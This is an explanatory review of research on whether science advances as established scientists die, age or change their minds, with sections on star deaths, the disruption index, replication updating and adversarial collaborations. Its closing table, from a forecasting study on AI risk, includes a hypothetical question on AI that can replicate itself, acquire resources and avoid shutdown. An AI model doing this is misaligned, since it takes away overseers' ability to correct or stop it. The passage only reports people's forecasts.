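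Graff Zivin at first drew a broader conclusion, saying in a UC San Diego account of the early results that when superstars die "the entire field contracts". The data could not show this, because they covered only the star's coauthors. When he and his colleagues also counted everyone else's papers, the contraction disappeared. The earlier paper had already suggested in its last lines, which cite Planck, that as one circle of researchers shrinks, another may slowly take its place.

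### The newcomers and their papers

The extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues sorted non-collaborators' papers by how their eventual citation counts ranked among all medical papers published in the same year. The percentages below come from their coefficients, using the formula 100 × (exp(coefficient) − 1). For the top 1 per cent of papers, the coefficient is 0.320, which gives an increase of about 38 per cent.

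| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Coefficient | Change after a star's death |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 | −3% |
| Second quarter | 0.008 | +1% |
| Third quarter | 0.031 | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.125 | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.232 | +26% |
| Above the 99th percentile | 0.320 | +38% |

The changes in the lower three groups are too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for the top group is uncertain because such papers are rare, and the data are compatible with anything from about 17 to 61 per cent. But the effect increases from each group to the next, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

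Most of the growth came from outsiders, meaning scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The researchers had instead expected the star's rivals within the subfield to take over. Only about 1 per cent of papers in these subfields were by scientists publishing for the first time, so the typical entrant was an experienced scientist from another topic. Because the subfields are so small, an outsider could have spent years on a closely related problem. The researchers checked for this by counting a newcomer's earlier papers in any of the star's subfields, and the result did not change.

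These newcomers had trained elsewhere, often long before, so they were not the new generation Planck described. If they replaced anyone, they did so by moving between subfields in mid-career.

The entrants worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on other literature. Most of the growth came from papers whose text closely resembled the star's paper. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited at least some of its work did not rise. The new papers also cited more recent sources and used more recent combinations of keywords.

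There is little evidence that the newcomers were rejecting the star's views. Papers by non-collaborators that did not cite the star increased by about 16 per cent, but those that did cite the star also rose, by about 8 per cent. The researchers also used the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the sources it built on. By that measure, the newcomers' papers did not radically disrupt the subfield, and instead added approaches alongside the old ones.

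The study measured who took part in research in a subfield, whereas the historical tests of age and acceptance measured who accepted a theory. No one asked the scientists what they thought, and Azoulay told Undark that he and his colleagues do not know whether the newcomers were turning against the star. Someone who applied a new technique to yeast spores may have agreed with everything Herskowitz wrote about them. The study therefore cannot show whether opinion in any subfield changed, or how much of any change came from conversion rather than replacement.

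### Blocked, deterred or short of room

Outsiders may have been absent earlier because stars rejected their papers and grant applications. If stars usually kept outsiders out this way, many of them should have sat on grant panels or edited journals. But in the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Leaving those six out of the analysis hardly changed the results. An eminent scientist can still write anonymous reviews or speak to a friend on a panel, though, and records of who held which position would not show that.

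Azoulay and colleagues prefer another explanation, deterrence. On this view, outsiders choose not to work in a subfield dominated by a star, without anyone having to turn them away. To test whether the data fit this explanation, they split the subfields at the median of each of several measures and estimated the effect of a star's death separately in each half. For the measures of collaborators' influence, they kept only subfields whose stars were among the more highly cited. The table shows the change in papers by non-collaborators after a star's death.

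| Measure used to divide the subfields | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's publications | +6% | +12% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
| Editorials written by collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

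Outsiders moved in more when the star who died had been more eminent, by every measure of eminence the researchers used. They moved in less when the star's surviving collaborators had more influence over journals and grants. Entry was also lower in subfields where everyone worked on very similar problems, cited one another heavily or often wrote papers together, but Azoulay and colleagues report that these differences were not statistically significant.

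The researchers stress that all these comparisons are correlations. The timing of a star's death is close to random, so the overall effect on the subfield can reasonably count as causal. But eminent stars are not spread randomly across subfields. They tend to work on important problems, which also attract outsiders. If outsiders enter a famous star's subfield faster after the death, that may be because more people had wanted to work on the problem all along.

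Several of the differences are also small compared with their margins of error. A rough check, which treats the two halves as independent samples, puts the gap between more and less cited stars at about one and a half times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about two. Of the four measures of eminence, only the star's funding shows a gap that passes this threshold. The negative figure for collaborators on grant panels rests on about a tenth of the subfields in that comparison, and its true value could be anywhere from roughly −23 to +11 per cent.

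Some later writers leave out these qualifications. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), an essay on how outsiders bring new ideas into a field, reports that the influx "did not occur" when the star's collaborators kept their editorial influence or their hold on funding. Yet even where collaborators had written more editorials than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 9 per cent, though this estimate was smaller and less certain than the one for the half below the median.

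Another explanation, which requires neither blocking nor deterrence, is that when a star dies and the collaborators publish a fifth less, journals have space and funders have money for other scientists. Undark suggests a version of this, in which editors who were receiving fewer papers from the star's circle may have started to accept papers from elsewhere. The large gap for funding fits this explanation at least as well as it fits deterrence, since the death of a scientist with large grants frees more money for others.

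If newcomers came only because the star's death freed up space, though, the rivals already working in the subfield should have expanded first, since they had the equipment and knew the literature. The researchers were surprised that they did not. This counts in favour of deterrence, because the star had not scared these rivals off. But they may also have been too busy to write more papers on the problem.

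Outsiders can be deterred even if no one behaves badly. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers and was not involved in the research, told Undark that a superstar can be powerful without exerting power, because many people in the field are invested in the success of the star's ideas. The philosopher Kevin Zollman pointed out that scientists usually have more ideas than time. An outsider with five promising projects may save for last the one that would need the longest fight. If enough outsiders do this, the subfield gets no new methods, even though no referee has rejected any.

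### Did science gain?

Azoulay and colleagues also found that the entrants' total number of papers and grants did not rise after the star's death. The papers they added in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written in other subfields. Whether this shift was an improvement depends on the value of the work they gave up, which nobody can observe. According to Undark, the entrants' new papers tended to be cited more than their own earlier ones. That suggests some improvement, but they might have written equally good papers on another topic.

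The conclusions changed between drafts. The abstract of a July 2015 version answered the question in the title with "Sort of". 

In the abstract of a later working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues went further and concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published article omits that judgement and draws no firm policy conclusions. It also gives reasons why a star's control of a subfield could be useful. A young subfield may progress faster if everyone shares the same assumptions and methods, and the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers.

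The researchers found that activity increased most where the star's own work had been losing momentum in the years before the death, which supports the stronger conclusion. Azoulay still leaned towards that conclusion in 2019, when he told Inside Higher Ed that superstars may "overstay their welcome" and that funders and journals should create more ways in for new people. His suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. If outsiders stay away because they are intimidated, changing the membership of grant panels may not bring them in, and money set aside for newcomers to a subfield might work better.

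### Stars who died old

The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young. For those who died at an advanced age, the estimated change in their subfields was small and imprecise. Three-quarters of the 452 stars had died by 67, and only a tenth lived past 73.

This is a problem for anyone who cites the study in support of Planck's principle, because its best evidence concerns scientists who died in mid-career, whereas the opponents who "eventually die" mostly die old. Perhaps older stars no longer discouraged outsiders, who could see that the stars' careers were nearly over, or perhaps their subfields had already moved on. The sample of older stars was also small, and all of them were still doing research when they died, so the result may not apply to scientists who had retired but kept their influence.

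### Reputation after death

Judging by citations, a leading scientist's earlier work does not lose influence when the scientist dies. *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan 2018; final version 2019) compared papers by 720 elite life scientists who had died prematurely with matched papers by scientists who were still alive. The dead scientists' papers received more citations after the death than the matched papers did, and the difference lasted for up to ten years, according to the first draft.

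A paper's quality can't change when its author dies, so something else must have caused the increase. The researchers attribute most of it to colleagues and friends who commemorated the dead scientist and so drew attention to the work. This seems to be more effective than scientists' promotion of their own papers while they are alive. The increase was largest for papers that few people had noticed before and for scientists who had died relatively young.

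This is consistent with the finding about outsiders, because the two studies count different things. More people may cite a star's old papers after the star's death, while a growing share of the subfield's new research comes from people who do not build on them. But it is evidence against the view that a star's ideas need the star's presence to remain influential. It also makes citations a less reliable measure of quality. If memorial articles can raise a paper's citations, the 38 per cent increase in very highly cited papers may partly reflect how much attention a subfield was receiving, and not only the quality of the newcomers' work.

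### Beyond the life sciences

Later researchers have reused these data for other purposes. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) draws on the same subfields but includes the death of a star scientist only as a control variable, so it is not an independent test of the original result.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other disciplines. Most biomedical researchers work in small groups on narrow problems, and a new laboratory costs little compared with a particle accelerator. Where research depends on expensive shared equipment, whoever controls the equipment may pass it on to insiders. Mathematicians, who often work alone, may face fewer barriers to begin with. Within medicine, the closest test comes from large clinical trials, which need a lot of organisation and money. The estimates for subfields with many trials were similar to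 the rest, but there were too few such subfields for a firm result. Azoulay told Inside Higher Ed that the findings might extend to other sciences with modest equipment costs, and that there was at least anecdotal evidence for this. A field can also open to newcomers without a leading scientist dying, such as when a new method makes old expertise less valuable, as deep learning did in AI.

Work outside science suggests that departures may matter less than the literature on star deaths implies. Sobchuk and Beheim found that arrivals mattered more than departures in novels. They contrast this with an earlier study by Beheim of how one opening move became popular in the board game Go. Most of that change came from individual players altering their habits, and very little came from turnover among players. Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that this is because Go players get immediate feedback when a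 bad opening loses them games. A novelist can write about the same subjects for forty years without any comparable signal. Laboratory scientists probably fall somewhere in between, since an experiment can fail within a week, but it may take years to find out that a whole line of research was a mistake.

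## Does researchers' work become less open to new ideas over a career?

The studies of star deaths measured how a subfield changes after an eminent scientist dies. Most scientists are not stars and stay in their field for decades, so testing the age claim also requires following ordinary researchers through their careers. The largest such study found that as scientists age, they cite older work, though they keep up with most of what is new. It also found that they write fewer papers that displace earlier work, but the measure used for this result is disputed.

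*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, May 2026) found that as researchers aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. A paper was novel if it drew on areas of research that earlier papers had not connected, and disruptive if later papers cited it without citing its sources. The study covered 12.5 million researchers who had each published at least three works between 1960 and 2020, according to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026). It counted academic age from a researcher's first publication.

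### Older references and familiar topics

An earlier version, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), followed about 1.1 million researchers with at least ten papers and careers of twenty years or more. Over a forty-year career, the average age of their references rose from eight years to twelve, and the share that were at least ten years old rose from 25 to 40 per cent.

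On average, the age of the papers a scientist cited rose by about one month per year of career. The rise would be twelve months a year for a scientist who cited the same papers for life, and zero for one who kept up completely. Someone who started publishing in 1980 would at first cite work from 1972 on average, and by 2020 would cite work from 2008, which is 36 years newer. James Evans, one of the researchers, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

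Scientists also vary a lot. In a smaller sample of 4,677, Cui and colleagues estimated that the age of the literature scientists cited rose by an average of 0.126 years per year of career, with a standard deviation between individuals of 0.191. If individual rates follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of these scientists cited more recent literature as they grew older.

Researchers also returned to familiar topics more often as they aged, and their papers covered fewer of the most popular topics in their fields. The second result is ambiguous, since a scientist who ignores popular topics may be stubborn or original.

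Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports another sign of attachment to early ideas, which is that the paper a scientist cites most over a career typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first paper. This is partly because scientists have more years in which to cite older papers. Someone who publishes from 1980 to 2020 can cite a 1978 paper in all forty years but a 2010 paper in only ten, so the papers she read early would dominate her citations even if she had no special loyalty to them.

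The evidence that older scientists attack new work is weaker. For the 2022 version, Cui and colleagues used a language model to sort citations by purpose, and counted every citation that compared or contrasted two works as critical, so "our method is faster than theirs" counted as criticism. The share of papers with at least one such citation rose by about 15 per cent over a thirty-year career, but longer reference lists could have the same effect. If each citation has a 3 per cent chance of being critical, the chance that a paper contains at least one is 46 per cent with 20 references and 53 per cent with 25, an increase of about a sixth. The researchers later had annotators label 20,000 citations by hand, using a stricter definition that required the author to challenge the cited work or express a different view.

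### Ageing, cohort and survival

The researchers followed the same people over time, so the rise in reference age can't come simply from older scientists having trained in an earlier era. They also found the rise separately among people who entered science in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s. However, following individuals doesn't rule out the effect of changes across science as a whole. The average age of references has been rising across science for decades, so a researcher whose habits only matched her colleagues' would also cite older work each year. The main regressions in the 2022 version have no term for the calendar year, so some of the extra month a year may come from this wider trend.

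The 2026 paper's analysis of disruption covered 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years. Early in their careers, about a quarter of them produced papers that ranked in the top 10 per cent for disruption, and that proportion then fell sharply in every field. The analysis followed the same people throughout, so the fall cannot be due to the most disruptive scientists dropping out.

But anyone who lasts forty years in science has passed a severe selection, and early work may count heavily in it. Imagine a profession in which each member has a 10 per cent chance of writing a striking paper in any decade, at every age. Of those who write one in their first decade, 60 per cent go on to have long careers, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Among the survivors, the share with a striking first decade is

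(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 per cent.

In later decades the share is 10 per cent. The survivors seem to decline steeply, although nobody's ability has changed.

This kind of selection probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, found the same decline among 206,130 scientists. It held in samples with different career lengths, among people who started in different periods, and after they adjusted for calendar time.

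Since 1994, American universities have not been able to make professors retire at 70. Cui and colleagues compared references in American and British papers before and after the change, and concluded that it had caused American scientists to cite older literature. They suggested that policymakers consider how retirement norms affect innovation.

The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) dispute this in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They point out that the gap between the countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. When they extended the same data back to 1974, they found no break at 1994, and the small divergence seemed to start around 1989. In another database, the Web of Science, the average reference age from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years for American papers and 9.9 for British ones.

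Even the gap of 0.3 years is surprisingly large for the proposed cause. If professors who stayed on past 70 cited work four years older than the average, they would have had to write 7.5 per cent of all American papers to raise the average by 0.3 years. They could have had the same effect with fewer papers only by changing what their colleagues cited. Cui and colleagues compared preprints with the published versions and found that older reviewers did push authors towards older references. It is unclear whether that influence was large enough to make up the difference within five years.

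### The disruption index and its critics

The finding about disruption depends on the disruption index. To calculate it for a paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, j the number that cite both it and at least one source, and k the number that cite a source but not the paper. Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

Suppose five later papers cite a paper but none of its sources, three cite the paper and at least one source, and twelve cite only its sources. The paper's score is (5 − 3) / 20 = 0.1. The score would be 1 if all 20 cited the paper and none of its sources, and −1 if all 20 cited the paper and at least one source.

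Larrègue and Gingras object that a high score shows only that authors changed what they cite. In their example, two later papers cite an obscure paper without citing any of its sources, and a third cites it along with one of its sources, which gives it a score of (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. With only three citations, the obscure paper scores more than three times as high as the paper above.

Averaging over millions of papers would cancel out random errors of this kind but not systematic ones, and the critics found signs of a systematic error in the study's country data. In Iraq 57.5 per cent of papers had a positive score and in Nigeria 56 per cent, against 26.9 per cent in China, although researchers in all three countries had an average academic age between five and six years. The ten countries with the highest shares of positive scores published about 1,800 papers each on average, and the ten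 with the lowest about 27,000. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small research systems may replace widely cited international references with local ones. If the index is sensitive to researchers' position in the citation network, it may be sensitive to seniority for the same reason. However, the country figures count any score above zero, while the age result counts only the top tenth, so a defender could argue that the Iraqi anomaly does not extend to the age result.

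The length of reference lists may also cause error. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 5 per cent chance of also citing each of its sources. About 60 per cent of those who cite a paper with 10 sources will cite none of them, compared with about 13 per cent for a paper with 40. Ignoring k, the first paper scores about 0.2 and the second about −0.74, even though the chance of citing each source is the same for both.

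This problem has led to a dispute over whether small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reported that small teams are still more disruptive after accounting for the length of reference lists, if researchers count citations over more than five years. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from about 60 million publications, after equalising the number of references. If scientists write longer reference lists as they age, the same bias would make them look less disruptive.

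Evans himself helped to develop an alternative. Fang and Evans (2025) argue in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* that the index mixes two kinds of contribution. Some papers start a line of research, and later authors cite them alongside the work that built on them. Others supply a tool, such as a piece of image-analysis software, and people who use it cite the paper alone because the tool's history doesn't matter to them. About 74 per cent of the citations that count as disruptive were isolated citations like these.

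Fang and Evans therefore scored papers separately for "foundation" and "generalization". The foundation score identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index did. It had a weak positive association with academic age, while generalization had a strong negative one. On this reading, older scientists are no worse at starting new lines of research, and the decline with age is mostly in producing work that others use in isolation. The result is fragile because some variants of the foundation measure also fall with age.

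Deng and colleagues used the same index but also asked whether later work soon displaced the disruptive papers. They counted papers that ranked both in the top 5 per cent for displacing their sources and in the bottom 5 per cent for being displaced by later work. The chance of publishing such a paper rose from about 1 per cent at the start of a career to about 2.2 per cent after forty years, but it fell in computer science and mathematics. Older scientists may be better at judging which new ideas will last, but fame could produce the same pattern. At a given level of disruption, papers by senior scientists attracted more citations, news coverage and grants, all of which help a paper stay in use.

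The rise in novelty may also be linked to the fall in disruption. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that more novel papers tend to be less disruptive, both across 41 million papers and within individual scientists' work. Anything that led older researchers to combine more distant sources would then tend to lower their disruption scores.

### What remains without the index

The finding about disruptive papers and the comparison between countries depend on the disruption index, but most of the other results do not.

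| Measure | Change over a career | Uses the disruption index? |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of references | 8 to 12 years over 40 years | No |
| References at least ten years old | 25% to 40% over 40 years | No |
| Repetition of topics | Rises, then levels off | No |
| Coverage of the field's popular topics | Falls | No |
| Papers with a "critical" citation | Up about 15% over 30 years | No |
| Novel combinations of sources | Rise | No |
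| Highly disruptive papers | Fall | Yes |

The most secure of these findings is the increase in reference age, which the researchers found in every field and in two databases. The increase is modest, and reference age measures reading and citing habits more directly than it measures openness. Larrègue and Gingras note that sociologists still cite Marx and Durkheim heavily, and that the preference for recent references is a judgement about what good research looks like. A biologist may cite a 1995 paper because it contains the best measurement, not because they resist new ideas.

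Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019), measured the use of new ideas without relying on citations, by searching biomedical papers for words and phrases that had only recently entered the literature. Younger researchers were more likely to use them. But the teams most likely to try out new ideas had a young first author, who in biomedicine usually does most of the research, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. If seniority mainly made people hostile to new ideas, adding a senior scientist to a team should have made it less likely to try them.

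### Scientists who keep changing fields

The average decline also hides differences in how people work. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, used 49 million publications by 3 million scientists to separate generalists from specialists. They modelled the number of fields F in which a scientist has worked as a function of the number of papers N:

F ~ N^β.

A high β means that the scientist keeps entering new fields. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each tenfold increase in his papers multiplied his number of fields by about 5. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, so the same increase multiplied his number of fields by only 1.7.

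Among scientists with careers of at least forty years, the quarter with the highest β (the generalists) were more likely than the quarter with the lowest (the specialists) to write highly disruptive papers at every career stage. Disruption fell with age in both groups, but generalists late in their careers were about as disruptive as specialists at the beginning of theirs. Generalists were also less attached to the literature of their student years, and they published fewer papers a year.

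The study can't establish that changing fields keeps scientists open to new ideas. The researchers calculated β from whole careers, so a scientist who stayed curious for some other reason would score highly on both measures. Generalists also wrote alone more often, so if the index gives small teams higher scores for technical reasons, it would raise generalists' scores too. The result about early literature is more persuasive because it does not depend on the index.

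### Beliefs, skills and incentives

Suppose three chemists aged 60 still use a method from their youth and cite the papers on it. The first thinks the new method is wrong. The second thinks it is right but has never learned to use it. The third could use it tomorrow, but her grant, students and reputation all depend on the old one. Their publication records would look the same, but only the first chemist might be entrenched. A trained collaborator would change the second chemist's work and a new grant would change the third's, but neither would do much to change the first's.

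Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding about mixed teams seems to fit the idea that many senior scientists resemble the second chemist. They may lack the time or training to adopt a new technique, but can still recognise a good use for it. The differences between fields also fit an explanation based on knowledge. In the 2022 version, mathematicians' references aged by about seven weeks per year of career, and medical researchers' by about two. Mathematical proofs do not go out of date, so an older mathematician's knowledge keeps its value. If the cause were a general loss of mental flexibility, we would not expect the effect to be roughly three times as large in mathematics as in medicine.

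Specialised skill also makes it harder to move to a new area. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues studied this using millions of papers and patents. They compared the journals cited in a researcher's new paper with those the researcher had cited before, and treated a larger difference as a larger pivot. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. This penalty appeared in nearly all fields and had grown over five decades. It also applied to researchers who moved to study COVID-19, even though demand for that work was enormous.

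This seems to conflict with the research on the deaths of star scientists, which found that outsiders who entered a subfield after its star died wrote unusually many highly cited papers. But those outsiders chose when to enter, and the subfields were so small that many had probably worked on closely related topics before. A pandemic draws in people with much less relevant experience.

The pivot penalty gives scientists of any age a reason to stay in their current research area, whatever they think of newer work. As with retraining in cliometrics, older scientists have less time to make up for what they lose by switching. A scientist who stays for this reason is not entrenched, and she may even tell her students to learn a method she will never use herself.

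Incentives can produce the same behaviour even when researchers don't lack skill. Evans compared well-known scientists to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. In the 2022 version, researchers who had their first highly cited paper within five years of starting out switched to older references faster than those who had theirs after twenty years. This fits Evans's comparison, because early success creates an audience and a reputation to protect. It also fits the explanation that researchers' beliefs become fixed, since people whose first idea succeeded have more reason to trust it.

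Researchers who moved to a new institution, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited more recent work than those who did not. They chose these changes, so they may have been more open from the start. But if the changes themselves have an effect, much of the apparent ageing depends on a scientist's surroundings and can be reversed. Fixed beliefs are the explanation closest to Planck's complaint about his opponents. These studies are least able to test that explanation because they recorded what scientists cited, not what they believed.

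## Do experts change their minds when evidence goes against them?

To find out whether scientists change their minds, researchers have to ask them what they believe before and after they see new evidence. In a large test of this kind, psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence seemed to warrant. Rival theorists of consciousness kept their theories after a joint experiment, and people with opposed views on AI risk barely changed them after two months of debate. The evidence didn't clearly favour one side in either of these two cases.

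### Psychologists and replications

During the 2010s, psychologists began repeating well-known experiments with much larger samples. Three of these projects, Many Labs 1 to 3, retested 51 prominent findings and confirmed 55 per cent. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured what psychologists believed before and after the results of such projects came out.

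McDiarmid recruited psychologists, from graduate students upwards, at conferences and through mailing lists. Each read summaries of three published findings in social psychology. One was that Americans given a map of a fictional city placed a rich resident further north than a poor one, while people in Hong Kong did the reverse. Participants estimated the size of each effect and the chance that it was more than trivial, which he defined as a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and answered again. Of the 1,820 who completed the first round, 1,096 remained after dropouts and exclusions.

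McDiarmid compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian, someone who combines old beliefs and new data exactly as probability theory requires. He treated each participant's belief about an effect as a bell curve with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the replication result as another with mean m₁ and standard error s₁. The updated mean is

m = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²),

so the more precise of the two counts for more. In his example, a psychologist expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85 per cent sure that it exceeds 0.1. The replication finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Her estimate should fall to about 0.07, and her confidence that the effect is more than trivial to 27 per cent. A psychologist who had been surer of her original estimate would have reason to move less.

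| Average confidence that the effect was more than trivial | Before | After | Ideal Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where confidence should have fallen | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Cases where confidence should have risen | 68% | 80% | 97% |

When the replication counted against a finding, the average psychologist went from thinking the effect was probably real to thinking it probably wasn't. That shift was about 60 per cent as large as Bayesian updating would have produced. When the replication supported the finding, the shift was only about 40 per cent as large. If the psychologists had mainly been protecting published results, they should have adjusted their beliefs more fully when the replication supported the finding.

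The benchmark may be too strict, because it assumes that the replication tested exactly the same effect as the original. Suppose a psychologist has read the results and still sees a 40 per cent chance that some change in procedure made the replication irrelevant. She should end up at about 28 per cent (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 63), as the participants did. But this probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Participants who gave a replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original still ended up at 17 per cent, while the Bayesian answer was 4 per cent.

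Personal investment made little difference. Participants who most wanted a finding to be true lowered their confidence more than others did when the replication went against it, largely because they had started out more confident. Among people with the same initial confidence, those who were one point higher on a five-point scale of investment ended up only about 2 percentage points more confident. Believers also showed little sign of criticizing a replication's methods more harshly once they knew its result.

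Psychologists who rated themselves as experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning also updated their beliefs no better than others, while those who scored higher for intellectual humility updated slightly more. McDiarmid asked a randomly chosen group to predict how they would respond to various possible results, and their beliefs changed somewhat more than they had predicted. *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), a UC Merced news item on the published version of the research, reports that psychologists were good at predicting how their beliefs would change.

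People can also underreact to evidence because they misread it. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave psychology researchers sets of four experiments testing the same theory. The more of the four results were statistically significant, the more the researchers believed the theory. That is sensible, but just counting successes can mislead. Suppose each experiment has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Two successes out of four then favour the theory by about 28 to 1, because that outcome has a probability of 37.5 per cent if the effect is real and 1.4 per cent if it isn't. A researcher who thought two out of four was evenly balanced evidence would update too little, even with no stake in the answer.

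McDiarmid's results are evidence against any general claim that scientists don't change their minds, but they are a weak test of Planck's claim about opponents. His participants judged findings drawn from a pool, and few are likely to have built a career on the ones they were given. They also answered in private, so nobody had to retract anything. He recorded their ages, but none of his eight hypotheses concerned age.

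### Rival theorists of consciousness

Adversarial collaboration is a harder test. Scientists who disagree design a study together and commit in advance to what each side's theory predicts. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) did this for two theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a network is connected, and the network that matters is mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to that process.

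Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and researchers who were committed to neither theory ran the experiments. They showed images to 256 people for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity using three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find this sustained synchronisation. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The second burst was mostly absent, and the prefrontal cortex carried less information about the images than the theory required. The results also supported some of each theory's predictions.

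The leading supporters of each theory stood by it. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised that activity at the back of the brain had lasted as long as the image, as they had predicted. Supporters of workspace theory looked for reasons why an image's disappearance might not trigger a burst of activity. These replies are not necessarily evasive, because each prediction depended on both the theory and assumptions about what the instruments could detect, and either could have been wrong. But if theorists can always blame the assumptions, agreeing on predictions in advance won't settle the dispute.

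Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, did concede a related bet. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would identify a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. In 2023 he accepted that they had not, and gave Chalmers wine to settle the bet. Conceding was probably easier because the bet had a deadline and he could lose it without giving up his theory.

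The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" and tried the method with several of his critics. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture published by the website Edge, he said that people rarely change their minds about things that matter to them, and that opponents tend to find new explanations when the results surprise them. But in his late eighties, he accepted a partial correction to one of his own findings. He had reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. The two reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that happiness kept rising with income for most people and levelled off only among the least happy.

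### Sceptics and the concerned on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same method for AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of this group.

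The participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Sceptics also saw more of the opposing case, because the organisers gave them reading on AI risk and arranged sessions with experts on it. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

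The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, a larger change in percentage points. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4, and only one cited a better understanding of something like an argument, namely how often other species had died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

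Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the deadlock, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments much as that side did. Sceptics argued that killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned argued that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably pursue human goals, that progress is fast, and that competition rewards carelessness.

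Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. Participants helped suggest about 250 questions, most with answers due by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. For each, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and what their risk estimate would be if it were. The researchers then calculated what the risk estimate would be if the answer were no. The table shows group medians for questions that mattered most to one side or the other. Because the researchers took each median separately, the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

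| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned's risk estimate if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
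| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |

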